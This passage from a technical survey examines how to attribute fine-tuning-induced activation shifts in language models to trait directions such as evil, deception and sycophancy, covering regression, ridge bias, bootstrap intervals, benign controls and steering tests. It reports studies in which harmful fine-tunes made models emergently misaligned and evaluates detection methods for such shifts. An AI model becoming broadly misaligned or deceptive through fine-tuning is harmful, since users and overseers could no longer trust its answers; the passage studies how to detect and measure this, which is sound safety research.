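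Near-duplicates can produce absurd results. Take two traits with a cosine of 0.95 and raw readings of 1.00 and 0.90. The joint coefficients are

- first trait: (1.00 − 0.95 × 0.90)/0.0975 = +1.49
- second trait: (0.90 − 0.95 × 1.00)/0.0975 = −0.51

If the second reading had been 0.95, the coefficients would have been exactly 1 and 0. A difference of 0.05 in one reading, which could easily be measurement error, changes the second coefficient from 0 to about −0.5. An analyst could then report that the second trait fell by half a unit, even though the model moved up by 0.90 on it.

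The safest way to handle such a pair is to merge the two traits into a single entry. The sum of their coefficients is stable, rising only from 0.97 to 1.00 when the first reading stays at 1.00 and the second rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Deception and dishonesty overlap less, with a cosine of 0.76, but they could also be merged, since few readers would need the distinction.

### Ridge regression and its bias

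Ridge regression keeps both traits and discourages large coefficients. It adds a penalty η‖a‖² to the squared length of the leftover, which changes the solution to

a = (G + ηI)⁻¹s.

With η = 0.1, the coefficients on the near-duplicate directions are 0.80 and 0.13 instead of 1.49 and −0.51. The standard error of each coefficient falls from 3.20σ to 1.16σ.

But ridge biases the joint coefficients, multiplying them by λ/(λ + η) along each eigenvector of G, where λ is the eigenvalue. For the near-duplicates, the eigenvalues are 1.95 for the sum of the coefficients and 0.05 for their difference. Ridge therefore keeps 95% of the sum but only a third of the difference, which pulls the two coefficients toward each other whether or not the traits moved together. If only the first trait had moved, by 1 unit, ridge would estimate the coefficients as 0.64 and 0.31 even with no measurement error.

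Ridge regression puts back some of the leakage that the unpenalized regression removed. In the worked pair, the same penalty gives coefficients of 0.14 for evil and 1.74 for deception. As the penalty grows, all the coefficients shrink and their proportions approach those of the raw profile.

Choosing the penalty η is hard. An analyst could fit the coefficients on half of the measurement prompts and pick the η that best predicts the shift on the other half, but coefficients that predict the shift well can still attribute it to the wrong trait. Steering experiments don't offer much guidance either. Pan and colleagues tried several penalties on Llama 3.1 8B with 20 questions per setting. Omitting the penalty worked best at their usual steering strength, but at 1.5 times that strength, a penalty of 0.5 beat omitting it by 15 percentage points. Reporting the coefficients at two or three penalties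 lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice.

### Error in the directions themselves

The standard errors above don't include error in the trait directions, which are also estimates. When Nghiem and colleagues re-extracted directions from subsets of the prompts, the average cosine with the originals was 0.94, and 84% were above 0.9. For paraphrases, the average was 0.88. The lowest cosines were 0.68 for subsets and 0.65 for paraphrases, which are angles of 47 and 49 degrees. Evil and deception in the worked example are 53 degrees apart, so a badly estimated direction can be almost as far from its original as those two traits are from each other.

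An error in a direction biases the joint coefficients, and more measurement prompts won't remove the bias. Suppose the model again moves 2 units along deception, but the panel's deception direction has a small error perpendicular to both traits. The table uses the cosines from the extraction tests as examples of how large this error might be.

| Cosine between the deception direction in the panel and the true one | Evil | Deception | Unexplained share |
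| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.76 | 11% |
| 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 44% |

A faulty deception direction accounts for only part of the movement, and the regression attributes some of the rest to evil. In the last row, the two traits seem to have moved almost equally. In this example, an error in the evil direction alone doesn't change the coefficients, which stay at 0 and 2. Accuracy therefore matters most for the directions of the traits that moved, but the analyst doesn't know in advance which traits those are.

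How much of this error comes from having too few examples? *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025)

 has a theorem that bears on this. With the trait examples held fixed, the theorem shows that the variance of a difference-of-means direction is inversely proportional to the number of comparison examples. Sampling error can therefore become very small. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a split-half reliability of about 0.98 for directions built from 38 to 177 misaligned answers each, meaning that directions from two random halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly after a correction for the smaller samples.

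More examples of the same kind don't help with the choice of prompts, however. Nghiem and colleagues have 150 activations on each side of a contrast, but only five system prompts. The error variance on each side is roughly

σ_p²/5 + σ_q²/30 + σ_r²/150,

where the three terms stand for variation between prompts, between questions, and in everything else. Asking 300 questions instead of 30 would leave the first term unchanged. The lower agreement after paraphrasing suggests that this term matters.

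To find out how many examples are enough, an analyst can copy the design of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). For each of 36 datasets, the paper compares directions from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs of activations with the direction from all 500 pairs, using 25 random draws at each size. For trait directions, the subsets should consist of whole system prompts that were not used to compute the reference direction, because shared prompts would inflate the agreement between the two directions. The subsets of Nghiem and colleagues have this problem, since each used three of the five prompts per side that produced the original direction.

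### A bootstrap for the whole procedure

A bootstrap can combine these sources of error in one interval. It repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the data, drawn with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. For a study with the layout of Nghiem and colleagues, one round would go as follows:

1. For each trait, draw five of the five trait-showing prompts and five of the five trait-suppressing prompts, with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice and others not at all.
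2. Draw 30 extraction questions, and use the same draw on both sides and for every trait.
3. Rebuild the trait directions and the Gram matrix.
4. Draw training runs from those that differ only in their random seed.
5. Draw 115 measurement prompts, use them for both the base model and the fine-tuned ones, and recalculate the average shift.
6. Calculate the joint coefficients.

After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of each coefficient's values form its interval. The rounds also show how often each trait had the largest coefficient. All of this uses stored activations, so it doesn't require running the model again.

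Resampling has to draw whole prompts and whole training runs, because activations that share a prompt or a run are not independent. For example, Nghiem and colleagues resample 36 complete training runs, rather than the 468 checkpoints from those runs, to calculate intervals for the error rates of their misalignment alarm.

With so few prompts and seeds, the bootstrap intervals will be too narrow. Bootstrapping five items understates the variance of their mean by a fifth on average, and bootstrapping three understates it by a third. Three seeds also allow only ten different resamples, so showing each run's coefficients separately is more informative. Resampling also doesn't measure how the results would differ with another team's prompts. Repeating the procedure with paraphrased prompts, or preferably with independently written ones, gives a partial estimate of that difference.

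### The inverse Gram matrix in steering

The most extensive test of G⁻¹ on language models is in steering. Pan and colleagues wanted a model to emphasize one value in its answers to questions about climate change without emphasizing others. The four values were factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. Ordinary steering toward several values adds Dw to the activations, where w lists the requested strengths. The corrected version adds DG⁻¹w instead, and the raw readings of that added vector are exactly w.

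Of the four kinds of directions, contrast directions overlap the most and classifier directions the least. A contrast direction is the average difference between activations under a prompt that embodies a value and activations under a neutral prompt. A classifier direction consists of the weights of a classifier that detects whether a question involves the value. The condition numbers of these two kinds differ greatly in all three models.

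| Model | Contrast directions | Classifier directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 1.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.8 | 1.74 |

We can't conclude that classifier weights avoid the overlap problem in trait profiles. In Llama 3.1 8B, a value's classifier direction had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.09 with its contrast direction, hardly more than two random vectors would have. The classifiers also learned to recognize a question's topic, which is different from how an answer treats it.

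To measure the effect of steering, a judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. The rate for a value is how often the judge picked the steered answer, so 50% means no change. The net effect is the rate for the target value minus the average rate for the other three. On 200 questions with Llama 3.2 3B, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the other values, whose average rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the rate for the target value rose from 55.2% to 56.8%.

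The correction also helped on the two larger models and with up to 12 values. It did worse than ordinary steering when the request combined two closely related values. With equal weights on social justice and future generations, whose directions have a cosine of 0.87, the net effect was 15.5% without the correction and 3.5% with it. The inverse needs large opposing coefficients to control such a pair, as with the near-duplicates above.

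These results support attribution only indirectly, because steering uses the inverse for a different purpose. Steering toward deception alone by the corrected method would add 1.56 units along deception and −0.94 along evil. Those amounts are the joint coefficients of the change, and its raw readings are 1 and 0. Ordinary steering by 1 unit along deception gives joint coefficients of 1 and 0, and raw readings of 1 and 0.6. The correction therefore removes the raw reading on evil by making the joint coefficients less specific to one trait.

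This difference allows a rough check of whether behavior matches the raw readings or the joint coefficients. If it matches the raw readings, ordinary steering should raise the other values and corrected steering should leave them at 50%. If it matches the joint coefficients, ordinary steering should leave them at 50% and corrected steering should mostly lower them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 49.4% with ordinary steering and 42.9% with corrected steering, which fits the joint coefficients. In Qwen, the ordinary steering rate of 57.1% fits the raw readings, but the corrected steering rate of 57.8% fits neither.

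Emphasis is a poor measure for settling the question, because an answer of limited length that says more about one value has less room for the others. When Pan and colleagues simply prompted the model to embody one value, its scores on the others also fell slightly on average. The benefit of the correction didn't grow steadily with overlap. A separate test on medical ethics had a condition number of only 5.3, yet the gain was 11.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for climate questions.

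Steering also avoids the main difficulties of attribution. The researcher chooses the movement, so it lies entirely within the span of the directions and its coefficients are known. With fine-tuning, part of the shift may lie along traits missing from the panel, and the directions the model moved along may differ from the extracted ones.

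## Separating trait movement from what all traits or all fine-tunes share

The direction missing from a joint regression may be one that several traits in the panel share, such as a general tendency to answer badly. If fine-tuning moved the model along this shared direction, the regression splits that movement among those traits.

### A common factor

Suppose a fine-tune moves the model 1 unit along a common factor, a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to both the evil and deception directions. The evil and deception directions still have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. Both raw readings are then 0.7, both joint coefficients are 0.7/1.6 = 0.44, and the two directions together leave 39% of the shift's squared length unexplained. An analyst would probably report that the model became somewhat more evil and somewhat more deceptive.

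That report fits the data, but so does the statement that only the common factor moved. One unit along the common factor is the same vector as 0.44 units along evil, 0.44 along deception and 0.62 along a third direction at right angles to both. Adding the common factor to the panel gives coefficients of 0 for evil, 0 for deception and 1 for the factor. Adding the third direction instead gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.62. Both models fit the shift exactly, so whether two traits moved or one common factor did depends on which model the analyst chooses.

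The problem is harder to notice when the panel has more traits. If seven traits all had a cosine of 0.7 with the factor and 0.6 with each other, the same movement would give each a coefficient of 0.15, and together they would explain 75% of the shift. The fit would look better than with two traits, and the result would look like a broad change in character.

Comparing many fine-tunes can help, as in the earlier check for constant ratios between readings. If a common factor is responsible, the regression residual should also point in the same direction for each fine-tune.

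### Removing the shared part from the directions

The simplest correction subtracts the average trait direction from each trait direction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies it to 171 emotions. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses a close variant on word vectors, making each emotion direction perpendicular to the average one to remove "generic emotionality".

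Before any rescaling, subtracting the average direction has the same effect as subtracting the average reading from every reading. In the earlier example where only deception moved, the raw readings were 2.0 for deception, 1.2 for evil, 1.0 for hallucination and 0.6 for sycophancy. Their average is 1.2, so the corrected readings are 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −0.6. The model seems to have become less sycophantic, although it never moved along sycophancy. Corrected readings always add up to zero, so they show only which traits rose more than average. If all four raw readings had been equal, the corrected readings would all be zero.

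Subtracting the average direction also creates new overlap. When p directions all have the same cosine with each other, every pair ends up with a cosine of −1/(p − 1), whatever the cosine was before. With only two traits, such as evil and deception, that cosine is −1, so their directions end up exactly opposite.

An analyst also has to reverse the directions for traits like honesty before averaging. Removing the first principal component instead of the average avoids this step, because reversing a direction doesn't change that component.

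Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, removed the first principal component from four emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The component held 61% to 64% of the directions' squared length. Before the removal, steering toward anger or surprise mostly made the voice sound happy. Fully removing the component changed the cosine between anger and happiness from +0.69 to −0.56. This is weak evidence that the model represents them as opposites, because anger, happiness and surprise overlapped about equally, and removing the shared component from three equally overlapping directions would give pairwise cosines of −0.5 whatever the directions represented.

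Full removal also ruined the anger direction for steering, lowering the average probability that a classifier gave to "angry" from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing only half of the component raised that probability to 0.29, well above the 0.16 for "happy". For surprise, both half and full removal made the result worse. Some of what makes a voice sound angry evidently lies along the component that anger shares with other emotions, though a direction that steers weakly could still be good for measurement.

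Part of the shared component came from the recordings. When Kuli built the directions from separate halves of the speakers, about a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared. Trait studies usually use the same questions for every trait, so researchers could run a similar check by giving each trait its own questions before subtracting anything.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* includes a second step that depends less on which traits are in the list. It finds the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to explain half the variance, and projects them out of every emotion direction. This removes variation in topic and style but leaves any component that the emotion directions share and neutral text doesn't contain.

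### Adding a general direction to the regression

An analyst can also keep the shared component and give it its own coefficient by adding a general direction to the trait directions. This direction has to come from outside the panel, because the average of the trait directions is a linear combination of them and adding it would make the Gram matrix non-invertible.

The table compares the methods on three shifts. Each cell lists evil first and deception second, and the last column also lists the common factor. The readings after subtracting the average are not rescaled.

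| What moved | Raw readings | Joint coefficients | Average direction subtracted | Common factor added to the regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception, by 2 | 1.2, 2.0 | 0, 2 | −0.4, 0.4 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Common factor, by 1 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Evil and deception, by 1 each | 1.6, 1.6 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Subtracting the average gives the same result for the last two shifts, while the larger regression distinguishes them. The larger regression is only slightly less precise here, with the standard error of each trait's coefficient rising from 1.25σ to 1.43σ. But it gets the second row right only because the analyst added the right factor.

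The Assistant Axis is one candidate for a general direction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between a model's activations as its default assistant and as other characters. It lines up with the first principal component of the directions for those characters. If the axis is fitted alongside the trait directions, a fine-tune that weakened the assistant character in general would get a large coefficient on it, and the trait coefficients would cover only what the axis doesn't explain.

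The axis overlaps with misalignment, though, so it is not a neutral background variable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a careful speaker. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions whose mean cosine with the assistant direction was 0.565. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The rate was still zero when Nadaf first made the directions perpendicular to the assistant direction, so the misalignment involved more than a weaker assistant character. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the harmful task, so it may have removed more than broad misalignment.

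### What harmful and benign fine-tunes have in common

Fine-tuning also shifts activations in ways that have little to do with the harm in the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and on secure code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In all four resulting models, activations shifted back toward those of the pretrained model that the chat model was built from. The cosine between each shift and the direction from the pretrained model to the chat model was between −0.75 and −0.80, so this direction accounts for 56% to 64% of each shift's squared length.

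Only one of the four, the LoRA model trained on insecure code, became noticeably misaligned (3.4% of its answers). It was the only one that moved toward the "persona" direction, the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between its movement and that direction was just 0.11, so the direction accounts for about 1% of the movement's squared length. The comparison somewhat favors the persona direction, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated it partly from the same LoRA models. All four fine-tunes used a plain-text format without chat markers, which may have pushed them toward the pretrained model. Still, misalignment tracked the very small movement toward the persona direction rather than the largest movement.

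A matched benign fine-tune directly measures what fine-tunes share. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They trained every model on 1,000 stories of each kind, with three seeds. Drift here means the length of the vector of seven raw readings.

| Model | Benign drift as a share of dangerous drift | Misaligned answers, dangerous runs | Misaligned answers, benign runs |
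| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 72% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | about 36% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 31% | 21.7% | 0% |

Eleven of the twelve dangerous runs finished above the 6% threshold for misaligned answers, and the twelfth, a Qwen run, finished at 5.6%. No benign run finished above 1.4%.

Measuring drift this way exaggerates movement along whatever the traits share, because that movement shows up in the reading for every overlapping direction. In LLaMA, moving one unit along the good-to-bad direction described earlier produces a vector of readings with length about 1.8. The 72% is therefore mostly a comparison of how far the two kinds of run moved along the shared component, and the ratio between their full shifts could be different.

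This shared movement appears much less in behavior. Domingues and colleagues trained benign controls for twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, using the same prompts, settings and seed, and the control models' behavior hardly changed. Without a control, a trait profile can therefore look like a change in character even when the model's answers have hardly changed.

The probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers can be misleading in the same way. Nadaf measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers. Harmful data from four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats (units of log-probability), and a matched benign mixture raised it by 115.2. But when the models wrote their own answers, a judge model found 26.9% misaligned for the model trained on harmful data and only 1.0% for the one trained on benign data.

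### Subtracting the benign shift

The correction subtracts the benign run's shift from the harmful run's. Because projection and regression are both linear, subtracting the shifts before either step gives the same result as subtracting the readings or joint coefficients afterward. Subtraction removes what the two fine-tunes share, but not leakage between traits, so separating the traits still requires a joint regression.

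Subtraction makes noise a bigger problem. If LLaMA's benign and dangerous profiles pointed in exactly the same direction, subtracting the benign one would leave 28% of the dangerous one, and independent errors of equal size would make the relative error about five times as large. Using the same base model and measurement prompts for both runs cancels some of this error, but random differences between training runs remain. In the first seed of Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tunes, the insecure-code model's cosine with the persona direction was 0.05 lower than the secure-code model's. Over four seeds, the average difference was −0.008, with a spread of 0.032, so the apparent effect of the data disappeared.

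The measured effect also depends on the choice of control. Training on safety-conscious stories, for example, could make the control model more cautious. If the harmful run lowered the harmlessness reading by 0.3 and the control raised it by 0.1, the difference would be −0.4, which overstates the harmful run's effect. The control should also match the harmful run in training length, because benign training can move a model a long way. In a longer benign run by Nghiem and colleagues, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

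A benign fine-tune requires a second training run. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the same model's shift on benign prompts. The paper compares pretrained models with their chat versions and measures how closely the shift between them aligns with the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests inside the chat model. When both models read the same chat format, the main direction of the shift had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. Subtracting the average shift on 200 benign prompts raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

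Some of that improvement follows from the algebra, because the average corrected shift equals the unscaled refusal direction minus the same harmful-versus-harmless difference in the pretrained model. Emergent misalignment poses a more serious problem. Its harmful behavior appears on ordinary prompts, so subtracting the shift on those prompts would remove the change the analyst wants to measure.

### Whether harmful fine-tunes share a direction of their own

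Harmful fine-tunes may still share a movement after the benign part is removed. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After their common component was removed, their shifts still had a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Nadaf warns that removing one shared direction from three shifts leaves correlated remainders even when nothing else is shared, which is why the value for random adapters is not close to zero. Three benign fine-tunes would be a better comparison because, unlike random adapters, they have learned from text, and their shifts might also be very similar.

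Drake and Eberstadt found much less in common. They extracted a separate persona direction for insecure code and for each of the same three kinds of advice, then compared the directions after whitening the activations. The cosine was 0.27 between code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. Directions from different training seeds on the same code dataset had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low values. The results do depend heavily on whitening, which lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

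These results may be compatible. Nadaf compared how far and in what direction whole models moved, while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. Models could move in a similar direction overall and still represent their misaligned answers differently. If the whitened cosines are right, a single "general misalignment" direction in the regression would capture only a modest part of what each dataset teaches, and the rest would still affect the trait estimates.

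### When the shared component is the harm

Subtracting a shared component assumes that it is irrelevant to the question. That assumption is hardest to defend when the component is the average of several bad traits. Emergent misalignment is broad by definition, so a component common to evil, deception and sycophancy may be what fine-tuning increased. Removing it from the directions would then give a nearly flat profile to a model that had become worse on every trait.

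The same can happen when an analyst estimates the common shift from harmful fine-tunes alone. Nadaf found that the reckless-speaker directions for code, medicine, finance and sports overlapped far more than random ones. Adding their shared part to the original model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same size did not. Subtracting what harmful fine-tunes have in common could therefore remove a cause of the misalignment, so the analyst needs benign fine-tunes to identify which part of the shift is harmless.

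Even a benign control could remove part of the cause of misalignment if benign and harmful training push the model in the same direction and misalignment appears only after the model has moved far enough. Nghiem and colleagues report something close to this in LLaMA and Gemma, where school mathematics and bad medical advice changed the profile in almost the same direction and the changes differed mainly in size. But distance alone doesn't explain their results, because two LLaMA runs that moved equally far along the main axis of drift gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

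Readers can't tell which of these cases applies if a paper reports only the difference between a harmful run and its control. Reporting the joint coefficients for both runs lets them see whether the control moved along the same traits, and undo the subtraction if they think the shared movement matters.

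## Testing corrected directions against behavior

Even an algebraically correct adjustment for overlap can leave a direction that no longer measures the trait it is named after. To check, researchers have to compare the directions with what the model writes. Most have done this by steering the model with the directions and scoring its answers. This evidence is indirect because steering causes a shift in the model, whereas a trait profile measures one.

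### Steering with corrected directions

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim ran the fullest test. They steered LLaMA 3 8B and Ministral 8B with six versions of the Big Five directions: the originals and those produced by regularized whitening, Gram–Schmidt, selective orthogonalization, soft projection and symmetric orthogonalization. They kept steering strength and everything else the same. The models answered interview-style questions from a personality questionnaire, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. A direction's effect on a trait is the difference between the two average scores, so it can't exceed 4.

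Each cell below gives the effect on the steered trait, then the largest effect on any other trait, ignoring signs. "Perpendicular" means the directions were symmetrically orthogonalized.

| Trait steered | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, perpendicular | Ministral, original | Ministral, perpendicular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.1, 3.5 | 2.9, 3.0 | 3.3, 3.3 | 3.1, 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.9, 2.6 | 2.2, 2.0 | 2.4, 2.0 |
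| Extraversion | 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.1, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3, 2.8 | 3.7, 3.1 | 2.7, 3.3 | 2.8, 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1, 3.1 | 3.2, 3.1 | 0.7, 1.2 | 0.1, 1.1 |

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim conclude that perpendicular trait directions don't have independent effects on behavior, and the table supports this conclusion. On average, the largest side effect fell by only 7% in LLaMA and 15% in Ministral, and it was still more than 90% as large as the intended effect.

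The small improvement may be real, though. Regularized whitening and symmetric orthogonalization probably produced the same directions in this study, so the differences between their results show roughly how much scores vary when a measurement is repeated. Those differences average about 0.1 and never exceed 0.33, while the score for openness in LLaMA fell by 0.5, from 3.5 to 3.0.

Ignoring sign, Gram–Schmidt had the smallest side effects of the five corrections in LLaMA, averaging 1.6 over all pairs of traits, against 2.2 for the symmetric method. But its conscientiousness direction lowered conscientiousness by 3.0, and its extraversion direction lowered extraversion by 3.1. These effects were full-strength but reversed, which is consistent with the sign flips described earlier. With its sign restored, the conscientiousness direction changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by about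 0.2 or less, although it still lowered extraversion by 2.3. In Ministral, Gram–Schmidt's advantage nearly disappeared (1.6 against 1.7), and the study tried only one order of traits.

Fluency also fell. For openness, the scores with the direction added and subtracted were 5.0 and 3.8 without a correction, and about 4.4 and 2.8 with the selective, soft and symmetric corrections. For extraversion, they fell from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim infer that orthogonalization removes shared components that fluent text depends on. But their uncorrected scores come from the earlier paper by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the two studies. If removing shared components caused the loss, milder corrections should have reduced fluency less than full orthogonalization did, but for openness they didn't.

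*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports a similar result for three sets of traits in three model families. Gram–Schmidt removed the geometric overlap, but behavior hardly changed. There was little overlap to remove, however, which weakens this evidence. The effective rank was 97% to 99% of the maximum for the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, and 85% for an ad hoc list of traits. If effective rank here means the participation ratio, 85% corresponds to typical cosines below 0.2 for a list of seven or more traits. Gram–Schmidt would have changed such directions only slightly, so steering with the corrected directions should have given nearly the same answers as steering with the originals.

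Feng and colleagues found much smaller side effects without any correction. In their earlier steering test, the nervous direction raised the nervous score by 83.8 points out of 100 and the careless score by only 15.4, even though the two directions had a cosine of 0.60. In another test, they held steering toward "outgoing" constant and varied steering toward "compassionate". Each unit of the compassionate direction changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by about 0.6.

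A cosine of 0.60 came with a side effect of 18%, while in Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's study a cosine of zero came with side effects above 90%. The cosine between two directions is evidently a poor predictor of how much steering one trait will change another.

### Why geometry and behavior come apart

Let b_k be the model's behavioral score on trait k, and g_k the gradient of that score, meaning the direction in activation space that raises it fastest. A small push of size α along trait j's direction changes the score by about

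α g_kᵀd_j.

Orthogonalization sets d_kᵀd_j to zero, but the side effect disappears only if g_kᵀd_j is zero. The later layers of the model determine g_k, and the extraction doesn't use them, so it doesn't ensure that g_k points along d_k.

Those layers can undo the correction even if they are linear. Suppose two trait directions are perpendicular, and the later layers triple the component along their sum while leaving the component along their difference unchanged. In coordinates, the first direction (1, 0) becomes (2, 1) and the second (0, 1) becomes (1, 2). The cosine between the two effects is then 4/5 rather than 0. Ghasemi and colleagues found a similar change between layers, where the same two style directions could be nearly perpendicular at one depth and strongly opposed at another.

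Real layers are also nonlinear, so the size of a side effect relative to the intended effect depends on steering strength. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the first unit of steering raised the nervous score by 32.6 points and the second by 51.2, while the careless score rose by 7.7 both times. The side effect was therefore 24% of the intended effect at strength 1 and 18% at strength 2, although the cosine stayed the same. Over a wider range of strengths, trait expression can rise and then fall. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports this inverted U across 50 behaviors.

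The traits may also be causally linked. A model that becomes anxious may start to make mistakes, and a model that writes one hostile sentence will probably continue in the same tone. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examines one such pair. Giving in to a user without evidence and changing an answer in response to good evidence both involve dropping an earlier answer, and suppressing the first can weaken the second. Such side effects are real consequences of changing the trait, so correcting the directions should not remove them.

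A causal link between traits is less of a problem for measurement than for steering. If a fine-tune changed only anxiety, and the anxiety then caused careless answers, a corrected profile showing only anxiety would be right about the source, though a behavioral test would still find both anxiety and carelessness.

### Different directions with the same effect

Steering tests have a further weakness, which is that a direction can pass one without being the direction that the model uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath give a mathematical argument for this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores, or logits, with respect to the activation at the steered layer. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

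J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. Whenever that space contains more than the zero vector, infinitely many directions steer the model identically, and no behavioral test can pick out the true one.

The algebra holds for only one prompt at a time because J differs between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect the next. To show that the null space is large, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations vary noticeably and found only about 60 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But they used 200 prompts, whose activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could also still change the model's output. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between activation variance and the null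 space.

They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. In the test with random perpendicular vectors, the average d for single traits ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. However, the added vectors had length one, and the steering vector, an unscaled difference of averages, may have been much longer. If so, the addition hardly changed it.

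They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the largest effect size for the difference between their steered outputs was 0.25. Two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent on this measure. In a test on several kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

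A separate test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured the change in the logits directly. These vectors moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen 2.5 3B, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so they were clearly not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the change was still smaller than when they replaced the steering vector with a random vector of equal length. This is expected from the geometry, because adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing one vector of length L with an unrelated one moves it by √2·L. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the two changes would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Only Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, shows a smaller response than the geometry would explain.

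Even with a large null space, some trait directions can give more accurate readings than others. A reading is d_jᵀδ, and adding a null-space vector v₀ to d_j changes it by v₀ᵀδ, which is generally not zero. Suppose d_j and v₀ are perpendicular and each has length one, and a fine-tune moves the model 2 units along v₀. The reading is 0 with d_j and 1.41 with d_j + v₀ scaled to length one. The two directions would steer the model identically at matched strengths, but only the reading of 0 is correct, because moving along v₀ doesn't change the behavior. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction gives accurate readings.

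Other studies also find that directions that detect a trait do not always steer it reliably. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five directions could detect personality in activations, but their steering effect depended strongly on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode it. *The Steerable Self* compared steering methods on small Llama models. Adding activation differences raised the judge's trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, while steering with linear probe directions was unreliable.

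Different directions can have similar effects on sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built sycophancy direction with directions for playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, taken from a library by Lu and colleagues. Each role direction had a cosine below 0.17 in absolute value with the sycophancy direction. The paper measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the answer that didn't. On average, the three role directions reduced this difference 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

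In Qwen, random vectors of the same length as the sycophancy direction lowered sycophancy by 1.10 on average, more than half of that direction's 1.97, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. In Gemma, random vectors lowered it by only about 0.2, against 0.88 for the sycophancy direction and 0.52 to 0.71 for the roles. The small overlap can't explain the Gemma result either, because the role directions there have cosines of zero or slightly above with the sycophancy direction, so any overlapping part would push the model toward sycophancy. The judge and peacekeeper directions have a cosine of 0.65 with each other in Gemma, but only the judge made a real difference.

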